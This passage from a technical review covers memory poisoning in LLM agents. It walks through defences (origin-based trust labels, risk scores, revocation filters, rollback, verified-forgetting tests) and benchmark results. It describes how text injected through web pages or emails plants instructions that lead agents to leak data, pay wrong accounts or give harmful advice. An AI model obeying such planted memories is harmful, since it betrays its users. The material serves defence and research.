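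The second protection AWS named is a pre-processing prompt, which has a model judge whether the user's input is safe. In the demonstration, the user made an ordinary request to read a travel guide, and the malicious text came later, from the website. A check of the user's message alone could easily have approved the request.

Another option is to ask the user before saving a risky entry. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to label each memory with its source, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. The score would rise if the text was meant to shape the agent's future behaviour or introduced an unfamiliar company or web domain. Payment details and security contacts would be given extra weight whatever their source. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the system would hold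 the new one until the user decided which was right.

In Forcepoint's example, hidden text on a web page names a false emergency travel provider. The contradiction check would catch this if memory already held the real provider. A new user might have no such entry, so the system would have to rely on the risk score. Approval also works only if users read the requests, and the fatigue OpenAI describes with link warnings could affect memory prompts too. An operator can show fewer prompts by asking only about entries that could cause an outside action.

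### Authority tied to an entry's origin

Another approach lets untrusted entries into memory but prevents them from authorising actions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes TMA-NM, in which software outside the model labels each entry with its origin when it is saved. The label depends on the channel the text came through, such as the user's prompt or a web page, and never on what the text claims about itself. Only entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, although the agent may still mention untrusted entries in an answer along with their source.

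The label must also stay attached when content is rewritten. An agent may summarise a web page or pass the page's text through a trusted tool, and the result can look as if it came from the agent or the tool. TMA-NM gives anything made from several inputs the lowest trust level among them. An attacker might also plant several entries that support one another, so the system does not count untrusted entries as confirmation.

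When the agent proposes an important action, the monitoring software looks at the value that determines who benefits or what changes, such as a payee or an email recipient. It then works through these steps:

1. If no untrusted memory suggested that value, allow the action.
2. Otherwise, allow it if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value.
3. If they don't, allow it only if the user has just authorised this exact action. The authorisation works once and becomes invalid if the recipient or amount changes.
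4. In all other cases, block the action.

In the tax example, the outside address came from a stranger's email. No trusted source confirms it and the user has not approved it, so the software would block the message on day 3 even if nobody had noticed the entry.

Louck tested the design on eight models and compared it with simplified versions of other defences. The table gives the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's action. In the last column, the attacker used one of the three methods above to hide where the content came from.

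| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with disguised origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Record of which entries an item came from | 0% | 47% |
| Permissions that assume memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. In a separate test with Mem0, it reduced attack success from 50% to zero over 96 runs. Louck also reproduced the *Trojan Hippo* attack, which succeeded in 78% of cases without a defence, 44% when a model judged whether entries were malicious, and 0% with TMA-NM.

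The zeros follow almost directly from the rule, since the attacks relied on entries that the software had already labelled untrusted. It is harder for an operator to know whether the labels will be right. TMA-NM's guarantees assume that each channel is authenticated, that the attacker does not control the user's approvals, and that the confirming sources are independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who had taken over two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third source brought the success rate back to zero.

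The label can mislead even when it is technically correct, as with the promotional "summarise" links that Microsoft studied. The prompts in those links count as user messages, so TMA-NM would presumably give an outsider's text the user's authority.

The proofs have limits as well. A program checked all 3,270 states that a small model of the system could reach with three memory entries and at most two sessions. It also confirmed that no single step could break the safety rule from any state that met certain conditions. Louck extends the result to any number of entries and sessions by an informal argument, and no program has yet checked the full proof. The proofs also do not cover answers that cause no outside action, where untrusted memories can still mislead the user.

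The main drawback is extra confirmation requests. If a new plumber emails an invoice, two independent trusted sources are unlikely to confirm the bank details, so the user must approve the payment. Louck has not measured how often this would happen in ordinary use. He suggests requiring more sources for actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments or bulk data transfers, and fresh user approval for the riskiest ones.

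Any such defence can look better than it is, because the model may refuse to leak data before the defence has anything to block. *PerMIT* (2026), which describes a newer memory defence, deals with this by trying to pass an address from memory directly to the email tool. Operators could test their own outgoing controls in the same way.

### What prevention misses

Defenders of scheduled deletion and review reply that some malicious entries will get into memory whatever the operator does. Gao and colleagues' MemPoison tests support them. Checks before storage were much weaker against split claims and dormant instructions than against openly harmful entries. Even with the best combination of defences, about one in ten attacks worked overall, and about one in seven of those that waited for a condition.

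Making such filters stricter soon blocks useful information too. Louck varied the threshold at which a model judged an entry malicious and found no workable setting. Attacks with disguised origins stopped completely only when the model also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed all legitimate actions, about a quarter of attacks succeeded.

MemPoison's results are much stronger evidence against filters at the write stage than against limits on outgoing requests, which it did not test. But those limits can make an agent less useful. Das and colleagues found that four memory defences reduced attack success to between 0% and 5% in most configurations, but the loss of usefulness varied widely and was sometimes prohibitive. An operator who relaxes a defence to keep the agent useful accepts that some attacks will succeed.

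A calculation shows what deletion adds. Suppose a write filter stops 80% of malicious entries, an outgoing control stops 95% of attempted leaks, and the agent runs one session a day, with a 20% chance that a session activates the entry. The expected number of leaks per attempted injection is then as follows.

| Protection | Entries kept for 30 days | Entries kept for 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 6 | 1.4 |
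| Deletion, write filter and outgoing control | 0.06 | 0.014 |

In this example, the two preventive controls reduce leaks a hundredfold, while the shorter retention window reduces them about fourfold. This supports putting prevention first, but the shorter window still removes more than three quarters of the leaks that remain after prevention.

Attacks differ in ways the average does not show. One that gets past an outgoing control today will probably do so again tomorrow, until someone fixes the weakness. Radware's attack could have kept succeeding in this way for at least 81 days. A planted memory with no expiry could have leaked data throughout that period, whereas a fixed seven-day lifetime would have ended each infection within a week unless the attacker planted the instruction again.

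Injected content can also cause harm without sending any data out. Radware altered the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory and got ChatGPT to give harmful advice. A limit on outgoing requests would not stop this, and TMA-NM does not block misleading answers. ChatGPT could keep giving harmful advice until someone corrected or deleted the false history.

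## Whether deleting an entry removes its influence

The calculations for expiry and review assumed that a deleted entry stops influencing the agent at once, which is true only if the agent can't find the same content anywhere else. Memory systems copy, summarise and merge what they store, and operators keep transcripts and backups, so deleting an entry may not change what the agent does.

### Where copies remain

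Suppose the email assistant from the tax example has held its planted instruction for three weeks when the user sees one suspicious entry on the settings page and deletes it. Lin and colleagues list transcripts, summaries, search indexes, learned lessons, shared stores and audit records as places where the content may survive. The table shows how it could come back from some of these, or from a backup.

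| Copy | How it arises | How the instruction could return |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | The system saves the session in which the agent read the email | The agent searches past conversations, or a background process summarises the transcript again |
| Summary | A model condenses several sessions into one text | The agent loads the summary, which may contain the instruction in other words |
| Search index | The system keeps searchable text separately from the entry | A search returns the indexed text |
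| Learned procedure | The agent writes up how it handled a tax question | The agent follows the procedure, including the step that copies the message to an outsider |
| Shared store | The system adds the entry to a team's memory | A colleague's agent retrieves it |
| Backup | The operator saves the whole store every night | The operator restores the backup after an unrelated fault |

An agent in the middle of a long task may also have the instruction in its current plan or working summary, and deleting the stored entry would not remove it from there.

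A copy of an injected instruction does harm only if it reaches a model. A defender can therefore tolerate a copy in an audit log that no agent reads, or in a backup until someone restores it, whereas someone deleting personal data for privacy has to worry about every copy.

Poisoned content often spread to other entries in the *MemoryDojo* tests, so copies that agents read seem to be common. Suppose a share *f* of bad entries leave a readable copy that lasts *C* days from the original write, while the entry lasts *T* days. The content then stays active for an average of (1 − *f*)*T* + *fC* days. If the retention window is 7 days and one bad entry in ten leaves a 90-day copy, the average is 15.3 days, more than twice the window.

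Even when no copy remains in memory, the assistant may read the stranger's email again and store the instruction as a new entry. Lin and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because deleting a record does not block a tool's access to the source. The user therefore has to delete or quarantine the email as well as the entry.

### Recovering a deleted secret

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured how often an agent could still produce a secret after the record containing it was deleted. In each pair of otherwise identical agents, one received a made-up private code, its memory system wrote a summary, and the researchers deleted the original record. The other went through the same steps with a neutral message instead of the code. The second agent could only guess the code, so any difference between the two must come from the earlier exposure.

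Each agent then answered one direct question about the code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the exact code in 68% of 200 pairs, and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar kinds of code and wording. The agents that had never seen the code got it right in none of the 400 pairs. When memory held only individual records and no summary, deleting the record stopped all recovery of the code.

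The test's design partly explains the high rates. The summary combined the original records word for word, and the model received everything left in memory with each question. The result therefore shows how often a model uses a surviving copy, but it doesn't measure how often real memory systems leave such a copy after deletion.

A second experiment is more worrying for operators who search a store for known bad text. Saleh and colleagues split each code into three labelled parts, kept them in separate records, and included a public rule for joining them. The whole code appeared in none of the 1,248 memory states, so a text search for it would have found nothing. Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models still produced the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, the models never produced the whole code, but they disclosed each remaining part in 66% to 100% of cases. Injected content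 could also do harm after partial deletion, since an outside address that memory still labels as the user's accountant is dangerous even without the rest of the instruction.

The researchers also tried deleting every summary made from the deleted record and rebuilding it from the remaining sources. Recovery fell to zero in every setting where deleting the record alone had failed. This worked because the benchmark recorded every parent of every summary. Most operators lack this information, so they could not yet do the same.

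A filter on new writes did not reduce recovery of the deleted code. It kept a protected fingerprint of the code and blocked any attempt to save exactly that text again, but the summary was already in memory. A reworded version would also have passed the filter.

These tests used secrets, and an injected instruction may behave differently. A model may repeat an old instruction without following it, or follow one that it wouldn't repeat when asked.

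### Procedures learned from bad procedures

A procedure can pass its faults on to later procedures without passing on any recognisable text. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on 50 command-line tasks over five rounds. After each round, a model that could see the existing procedures wrote new ones based on the agent's work, and the agent stored all of them. Performance improved for three rounds and then fell. The researchers tried two ways of repairing the final store.

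| Store | Procedures | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 105 | 62.3% |
| After round 5 | 179 | 50.0% |
| Round 5, without the 8 procedures identified as harmful | 171 | 51.7% |
| Round 5, also without everything derived from those 8 | Not given | 56.7% |

Deleting the harmful procedures recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Deleting the procedures derived from them as well recovered 6.7, but this needed a complete record of each procedure's origins, which Shang and colleagues say existing procedure libraries don't keep. In one case, a faulty procedure for resolving conflicts between file versions had led to two others, for merging and for reordering changes. Both stayed in the store after the researchers deleted the original, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

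The procedures were defective rather than malicious, so the study doesn't measure how well an attacker's procedure would survive. The effect sizes are also uncertain. The study made three attempts at each of 50 tasks, so 1.7 points corresponds to two or three attempts, and the published confidence intervals are about 30 points wide.

Shang and colleagues conclude that procedures need checking before the agent may use them. Their results support this, since an agent that used their checks solved 72% of the tasks with only 37 procedures. They also conclude that no later cleanup can restore the lost performance. That claim is too strong, because an operator who had saved the store after round 3 could restore it. Doing so would discard 74 later procedures, which on balance had made the agent worse. The study is better evidence against deleting bad entries one at a time than against cleanup in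 general.

### When an agent cleans up its own memory

In both studies above, the researchers knew exactly which records to remove. In everyday use, someone may instead ask the agent to tidy its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases from office work, daily life, and code and science. In one case, a supplier's document gives payment details valid only until 30 June. The agent stores them without the end date and could later send a July payment to an obsolete account.

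Each case has three stages. In the first, the agent encounters the bad content during a normal task and may store it. In the second, an ordinary request shows whether the agent retrieves the content, relies on it and causes the harm defined for that case. In the third, the agent receives the same general request to clean up its memory, whatever the case. Chen and colleagues ran all 310 cases on 24 configurations, which combined two agents (OpenClaw and HERMES), four memory systems and three models.

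The bad content reached memory and stayed there in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. The agent repaired its memory in 56.1% of the cases where the content had been stored. A repair counted only if the bad content was gone or neutralised and every required genuine memory was still there. The researchers judged this from the contents of the store, so an agent got no credit for merely claiming to have deleted something.

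The remaining 43.9% therefore includes both cases where the agent deleted too much and cases where the bad content survived. The request named no entry, so in some cases the agent presumably failed to find the content rather than to delete it. With the same agent and model, replacing the agent's built-in memory with another memory system changed the repair rate by as much as 41.3 percentage points.

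The second and third stages started from separate copies of the same poisoned store, so *MemSecBench* shows whether the store looked clean after a repair, but not whether the agent would then have behaved safely.

### Entries marked invalid but kept

Some memory systems keep outdated entries on purpose. Under soft revocation, the system marks an entry invalid but keeps it in the store for audits and questions about the past. Quarantine relies on the same kind of mark, so a quarantined entry is harmless only if something checks the mark before the text reaches the model.

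In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether a revoked policy still influences an agent's actions in five memory systems. They gave each system an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new policy that prohibited it. An agent was then asked an ordinary question on the subject and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The test covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each pair.

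The researchers stored the policies in two ways. In the first, they wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the system supported that. In the second, they supplied plain text and left the system to detect that one policy had replaced the other.

| System | Old policy written in the system's own format | System had to notice the change in plain text |
|---|---|---|
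| Graphiti | Marked invalid but still returned | Marked in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Mem0, default settings | Marked as expired and withheld | Marked in none |
| Mem0, default filter switched off | Marked as expired but returned | Marked in none |
| langmem | Deleted | Marked in none |
| cognee | Deleted | Marked in none |
| Zep | Not possible through its interface | Marked in 6 of 9, but applications can't see the mark |

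The main results come from Graphiti and Mem0 with its filter off, the two configurations that returned a policy they had verifiably marked. Each returned the revoked policy in all 81 scenario-model pairs and ranked it above the replacement. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked higher because they tended to use more absolute wording. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%.

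| Defence | Graphiti | Mem0, filter off | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
| Prompt telling the model to ignore outdated facts | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action against current policy | 19.0% | 17.2% | 18.1% |
| Filter that withholds revoked records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prompt helped little because the model received only the text of the two policies, without the database mark showing which was outdated. The check of the chosen action did better, but the researchers had given it an unrealistic advantage by supplying the text of the revoked policies. The filter removed the problem by keeping the revoked policy from reaching the model. Mem0 has such a filter on by default, and with it on, agents took no unsafe action in 810 trials. Agents also took no unsafe action in the two configurations that deleted the old policy.

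#### How far the results apply to injected content

Eight of the nine scenarios used old policies written by the organisation itself, such as one that let a single reviewer approve a software release. Only the ninth, the "stored access directive", resembles an injection, because its revoked text instructs the agent to grant access. Agents obeyed it in 115 of 180 trials (63.9%) without a defence and in none with the filter. One scenario is too few to estimate a general rate for injected instructions. An injected instruction may also have no newer entry that contradicts it, which could make it more influential if it reaches the model.

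The rate of unsafe actions averaged 43.1% but varied widely between scenarios. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials in the four scenarios without an explicit safety rule in the system prompt, and in 12.9% of trials in the five with one. Most of the unsafe trials in the second group came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The two groups used different actions, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Rates also varied by model, from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

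#### When the agent records its own decision

The filter reduced the rate of unsafe actions to zero in trials where the agent made one decision and saved nothing. Shen and colleagues then let agents on Graphiti save their decisions. When an agent had followed the revoked policy and the researchers wrote its decision directly to memory, the decision became a current entry with no mark on it. A new agent working on a related task then took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, even with the filter on. Two tasks later, the rate was 83.1%.

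When the decision went through Graphiti's normal extraction process instead, the rates were only 7.5% and 12.8%, because Graphiti stored few of the decisions. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions in memory is closer to the first case. In both cases, revoking the original record left its consequences in place, and deleting it would have done the same.

A second agent is not an independent check on the first if both use the same store. Without the filter, when a reviewing agent was asked which action the policy required, it chose the unsafe one in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent had already done so. Neither agent took the unsafe action when the filter was applied to every agent's reads, but filtering only the first agent's reads would not have protected the reviewer.

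For systems that hide the mark, Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares the retrieved facts and, when two conflict, withholds the older one. It caught only 4 of 14 revoked records on Zep. The guard would do little against an injected entry that nothing in memory contradicts, so operators of these systems would do better to delete the entry and look for copies.

### Restoring an earlier state

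With rollback, the operator doesn't have to trace which entries in the store came from the bad one. If the operator restores memory to a point before the bad entry was written, every summary, merged fact and procedure made from it disappears too, because none of them existed yet. The operator also loses the genuine entries written after that point.

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a rollback system for agents that use Google's Agent Development Kit. It works in three steps:

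1. Each time the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem adds the event to a permanent log and saves a snapshot of the whole memory.
2. It attaches a short description of what changed, so that a user can ask in plain language to go back to before a certain update. A search over these descriptions finds the matching version.
3. It makes that version the active one, and all later reads see only what it contains.

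Su and colleagues tested this on long conversations in which facts changed. Agents using their method answered questions more consistently with the restored state than agents using simpler methods. The study was not designed to test recovery from an attack, and it excludes effects outside the agent's memory, such as the tax details that the email assistant has already sent.

Other undo functions restore less. The session rewind in Google's kit restores only one session's state, so it could leave a planted entry in long-term memory. Google's Vertex AI can return a single memory to an earlier revision. This would help if a merge had added injected text to a genuine entry, but it would not clean any other entry.

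#### Choosing the snapshot

A plain-language request works if the user knows what to undo, but after an attack the operator often doesn't know when the first bad write happened. Restoring a snapshot taken after that write leaves the injected instruction in place, and restoring one from long before it discards genuine entries unnecessarily. If an assistant gains ten genuine entries a week, going back to a three-month-old snapshot would delete about 130 of them.

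The write log is the best place to start, because it may show when the agent first read the attacker's text. Without a good log, the operator can restore snapshots in a sandbox and test them. By starting in the middle and halving the range after each test, the operator can search 1,000 versions with about ten snapshots, provided the bad content stayed in memory once it arrived.

But each test has to be reliable. If a planted entry activates in 20% of sessions, the operator needs 14 harmless sessions to reduce the chance of missing it to 4.4%. A miss makes a contaminated snapshot look clean, and the search moves on to later ones. An instruction triggered only by a certain date or a rare subject could pass every test. The search also fails if the operator has deleted all the snapshots from before the attack.

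Rollback can bring back deleted content. If a reviewer deletes an injected entry in March and the operator restores a February snapshot in May because of a different fault, the entry returns. Lin and colleagues require a rollback to reapply all later deletions and access restrictions to the restored version, which means keeping a list of them outside the snapshots.

#### Repairing only what depended on the bad entry

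*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a way to keep more of the genuine work, using a graph that links each memory to the claims, plans and actions that relied on it. Once someone has identified the faulty memory, the system follows these links, keeps anything that has independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the answer. For example, if a summary contained both the tax instruction and the user's preferred accountant, the system could keep the preference if the user had also stated it elsewhere.

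In tests on shopping, travel and customer support, this method gave the highest immediate recovery of those compared. It depends on a complete and accurate record of what the agent read, concluded and did, because missing links let contaminated entries survive and false links remove good ones. Faults, especially those caused by outdated information, recurred more often than when the system recomputed more of its work. The results come from a single run of each configuration. Like ChronoMem, the method repairs only what the agent itself maintains. Rerunning a step that bought something or sent a message requires a tool that can reverse the first attempt.

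Where repair by links is too uncertain, an operator can combine it with rollback. Lin and colleagues describe a method that restores the state from before the injected content arrived, then replays later events without that content. This preserves more genuine work than plain rollback, but the agent must be able to repeat the later steps predictably.

### Testing whether a purge worked

Checking that an entry has disappeared from a list isn't enough when summaries and other copies may remain. Lin and colleagues define verified forgetting as a limit on how often tests can still recover the deleted content. For every deleted item *X*, it requires

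Pr(a probe recovers *X* after deletion) ≤ ε

A probe is a question or series of questions drawn from a stated set. The operator chooses ε before testing and states which stores, tools and interfaces the claim covers. The operator should count a probe as a recovery if the agent acts on an injected instruction, even if it never repeats the text.

An operator could test a purge with harmless content in this way:

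1. Create two identical test accounts. In one, have the agent read planted text through the routes an attacker would use, such as web pages and emails. Include made-up facts and harmless standing instructions, such as adding a code word to replies on a certain subject. In the other account, use neutral text.
2. Run ordinary tasks until the system has written summaries, merged entries and learned procedures.
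3. Confirm that the agent in the first account recalls the facts and follows the instructions. If it doesn't, passing the later steps would prove nothing.
4. Purge both accounts and remove the planted pages and emails.
5. In new sessions, ask about the facts directly, in other words, through related subjects and over several turns. Repeat the tasks that activated the instructions in step 3.
6. Search the full replies and tool calls for the planted content. Then give a model any stored text that remains and see whether it can recover the content from that.
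7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 after the next background jobs have run, and again after restoring a backup.
8. Put the planted pages and emails back, let the agent read them, and measure separately how often the content returns from its source.

The second account shows how often the agent produces the content by chance. The full replies matter in step 6 because automatic scoring can miss a leak. In the *AfterDeleteBench* tests, Mistral and Phi-3 models scored zero with one answer format, but about three quarters of their replies contained the secret outside the field that the scoring software read. The second half of the step covers text that the current search doesn't return but that a different query or a change to the search system might.

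If none of *n* independent tests recovers anything, the operator can be 95% confident that the true recovery rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Showing that the rate is at most 5% takes 59 tests, and at most 1% takes 299. Each test should use a different planted item, because asking 59 questions about one item shows only whether the purge worked on that item. If the deletion is meant to be selective, the operator also needs to check that the agent still recalls its genuine memories, since an empty store would pass every other part of the test.

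Harmless test text is probably easier to remove than an attacker's. Lin and colleagues describe MemMorph, an attack that tunes planted memories to survive rewriting by the memory system. Operators can make the test stricter by finding out what kind of text their own summariser keeps most reliably and planting text of that kind.

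## What short retention costs in usefulness and evidence

Even a purge that passes all those tests deletes things the user wanted the agent to remember, and it may also delete the malicious entry before an investigator can examine it. How short a retention window someone will accept depends largely on how much weight they give these two losses.

### How much one deletion takes with it

In the *AfterDeleteBench* tests, a deleted secret stopped coming back once the researchers also removed and rebuilt every summary made from it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measured how many other memories such thorough deletion destroys.

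The LinEra system encrypts every memory entry. It computes the key for a derived entry from the keys of its sources, so destroying one message's key makes everything derived from that message unreadable, even in old backups. LinEra treats everything the model could see when it wrote an entry as a source, whether or not the model used it. This rule removes every copy of a deleted message within memory, but it also erases unrelated entries that the model wrote while the message was in its context.

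Ameur and colleagues used ten long conversations, totalling 5,953 turns (single messages), from LoCoMo, a benchmark for long-term memory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the memory in two ways. In one, it summarised each whole session and extracted facts from it, with some earlier memories in view. In the other, it extracted facts from four turns at a time, without earlier memories. The researchers deleted turns at random, then asked only questions whose evidence had survived. They scored answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

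| Result | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Derived memories erased after deleting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories erased after deleting 10% of turns | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score with nothing deleted | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% of turns | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after deleting 10% of turns | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% and rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

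The size of the summarised unit matters because one deleted turn is enough to erase an entry. If an entry depends on *f* turns and the operator deletes a random share *p* of all turns, the entry survives with probability

(1 − *p*)^*f*

With four-turn windows, an entry depended on 3.8 turns on average, so about 96% of entries should survive the loss of 1% of turns. With whole sessions, the average was 181.5 turns, although a session had only about 22. The rest came from earlier summaries the model had read, which depended on older turns. Averaged over all entries, the formula predicts that 77.2% of entries would be lost, close to the measured 73.0%.

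A retention window would behave differently from random deletion because it removes the oldest turns first. All the turns in one session are about the same age, so a summary of that session alone can expire with them, and little is lost early. The greater danger is summaries that build on older summaries. If a summary takes the age of its oldest source, one written today could expire tomorrow because the model read a month-old summary while writing it. In an earlier run with a smaller model, deleting 1% of turns erased 74.8% of derived memories. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated that run as if each summary had drawn only on its own session, the loss fell to 18.9%. Operators who use short lifetimes should avoid showing old summaries to the model that writes new ones.

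The agent can recover most of the loss by writing new memories from the turns that remain. After 1% of turns were deleted, this meant summarising 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. But it works only if the operator still has the conversations, so a short retention window for transcripts would prevent it.

Small windows also have drawbacks. They need more model calls, and they copied 68 of 71 planted secrets word for word into memory, compared with 60 for whole sessions. An injected instruction might be preserved just as exactly, though the study did not test that.

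### What agents lose in ordinary work

LinEra's figures show what an agent loses when all traces of particular messages are removed. Other studies give a rough idea of what it loses with less memory overall.

A full purge can make an agent less useful. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), removing all long-term memory from Agent-S2, an agent that operates a phone, reduced the share of tasks it completed within three attempts from 45.0% to 25.0%. A purged agent would start learning again at once, so the average loss from a monthly purge should be smaller.

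Deleting records selectively can leave an agent nearly as useful as before. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested agents that query hospital records, plan driving routes and detect network attacks. Deleting records that an agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period shrank its memory by 60% to 85% and lowered its performance by at most 1.5 percentage points. In the same study, a hospital agent that stored everything it did scored lower (13.0%) than one that never added to its first 100 records (16.9%). The experiments mostly used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

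The deletion rule in that study was based on use rather than age, so it would spare a malicious entry that the agent retrieves often. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) tests a policy closer to expiry, which deletes the oldest entries first. It scored 0.602, slightly above the 0.589 of a more complex policy that considered importance. But the policies took effect when memory reached a size limit, so the result doesn't show how much a lifetime of 7 or 30 days would reduce performance.

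Keeping old entries also has drawbacks. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) finds that agents rely substantially on outdated or invalidated memories, which ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) notes that obsolete values can corrupt current answers, but discarding history can make later questions unanswerable.

The timing of deletion also matters. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), the coding agent Mini-SWE-agent solved 31 tasks when deletion at the 25% level took effect immediately and 69 when it was delayed. These deletions happened within a single run, not between sessions, but the result suggests that operators should avoid expiring notes the agent still needs for an unfinished task.

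#### The cost of other defences

Supporters of prevention could argue that their defences disturb ordinary work less than short retention does. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how much four defences disturb an agent's work when nobody is attacking. He ran half of the LoCoMo conversations, each cut to 150 turns, through an agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Mem0, and repeated each configuration three times.

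| Defence | Harmless items blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known injection phrases | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Source check before storage | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Model check before storage | 9 of 2,250 turns | 1.5% |
| Model check at retrieval | 169 of 7,650 retrieved memories | 3.0% |
| All four together | 9 turns and 101 retrieved memories | 4.5% |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margin of error was between 2.4 and 4.6 points either way, so the test could have missed a loss of a point or two. The source check had nothing to act on because LoCoMo turns carry no source labels and the system treated them all as the user's, so its zero result is weak evidence of how it would affect an assistant that reads the web.

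Bhowmik did not test expiry, purges or periodic review, so his results can't show whether they reduce usefulness more or less than these defences. He did find that measuring accuracy alone can miss the loss of relevant memories. The check at retrieval withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, 26 were relevant to the question, but only 3 of those omissions turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

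*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that an agent that has lost a fact may decline to answer or confidently give a wrong answer. Expiry could cause the same failures, and an operator would notice them only by asking the agent about things it should still know.

### Estimating the cost of a lifetime

Since these studies don't measure expiry by age, operators need to estimate its cost from their own data. Suppose the need for an entry halves every *h* days after it is written. A lifetime of *T* days then removes this share of its later uses:

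2^(−*T*/*h*)

A 30-day retention window prevents about 5% of an entry's later uses if the need for the entry halves every week, as it might for notes on a support ticket. It prevents 89% if the need halves every six months, as it might for a dietary preference. A single window for all entries would therefore keep the notes too long or delete the preference too soon.

The operator can use the log of later retrievals instead of an assumed half-life. The operator records the entry's age at each retrieval, then calculates the share of retrievals that involved entries older than the proposed limit. If the share is 3%, the limit would affect about 3% of retrievals, some of which made no difference to the answer. Expired entries can't appear in the log, so the operator needs a test group whose entries are kept longer.

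The operator can also test whole tasks. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports how much of memory's ordinary value survives an attack, and the same idea works for expiry:

value kept = (score with expiry − score without memory) ÷ (score with full memory − score without memory)

Lin and colleagues propose setting a minimum score before testing, higher than the agent achieves with memory switched off. Without such a minimum, an operator could make memory look very secure by leaving the agent with almost none.

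### Why the write log should outlast the memory

Short retention can also destroy evidence. If an entry expires after a week and a user notices fraud three months later, investigators can't inspect the entry. Microsoft treats auditability and chain of custody (a record of who held and changed something) as conditions for safely expiring memory during incident response.

The write log needs to cover the entry's lifetime, the delay before anyone notices the harm, and the investigation. With a 30-day lifetime, a 90-day delay and a 30-day investigation, the log must be kept for 150 days after the write. Cutting the lifetime to 7 days reduces this only to 127 days, so a company that sharply shortens memory retention still has to keep its log for nearly as long.

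Counting the log period from deletion is safer for long-lived entries. If the log keeps each write for 180 days, a procedure written seven months ago may still be in use after the record of its origin has gone. The count should start only when the original entry and all entries derived from it have been deleted, because investigators may need to trace the derived entries back too.

#### Keeping the evidence away from the agent

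Soft revocation would preserve the evidence, but it leaves the text in the agent's store, where one missing filter can expose it. Keeping a hash or a sealed copy is safer.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. If investigators find a suspected copy in a backup, they can compute its hash and check whether it matches the one in the log. An agent that read the hash could do nothing harmful with it. But a hash can't reproduce the text, and changing a single letter gives a different result. Short texts are also easy to guess. Someone who knows all of a sentence except a five-digit door code could try all 100,000 possible codes. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

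To preserve the wording, the memory service encrypts each entry with a public key, which cannot decrypt it, and sends the encrypted copy to a separate archive. Only investigators hold the private key needed to decrypt the copy, and the agent has no tool that reads the archive. A hash in the log shows whether anyone has altered the copy.

The operator has to make the sealed copy before deletion, especially with a system like LinEra, which makes erased text unreadable to investigators as well as attackers. LinEra leaves the links between entries visible, so an investigator could still see, for example, that an erased entry had four descendants. Lin and colleagues also note that dependency records don't have to keep the deleted text. They exclude the audit history from rollback, so restoring an earlier version of the memory does not erase the record of what happened since.

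Keeping old text carelessly is a privacy risk. Ameur and colleagues found that Mem0 2.2.1 stores the text of deleted memories unencrypted in a separate history database. In one test, Mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, but six secrets were still in that database afterwards. Text kept this way might help an investigator, but a thief might also use it.

### When erasure and preservation conflict

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, for instance when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions include data the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. A general wish to have evidence in case of a future attack is a weaker reason, and the operator would have to justify keeping each kind of data for a stated time. The log is covered even though it omits the text,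 because a user name and a session time are personal data too.

In the United States, an organisation that reasonably expects a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant records and suspend their routine deletion. Microsoft applies the same retention rules and investigation procedures to Copilot's memory as to email, chat and documents, so a rule meant to preserve a mailbox could presumably also keep a memory entry past its planned lifetime.

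The conflict between short retention and a duty to preserve entries is often smaller than it looks, because the duty doesn't require letting the agent use them.

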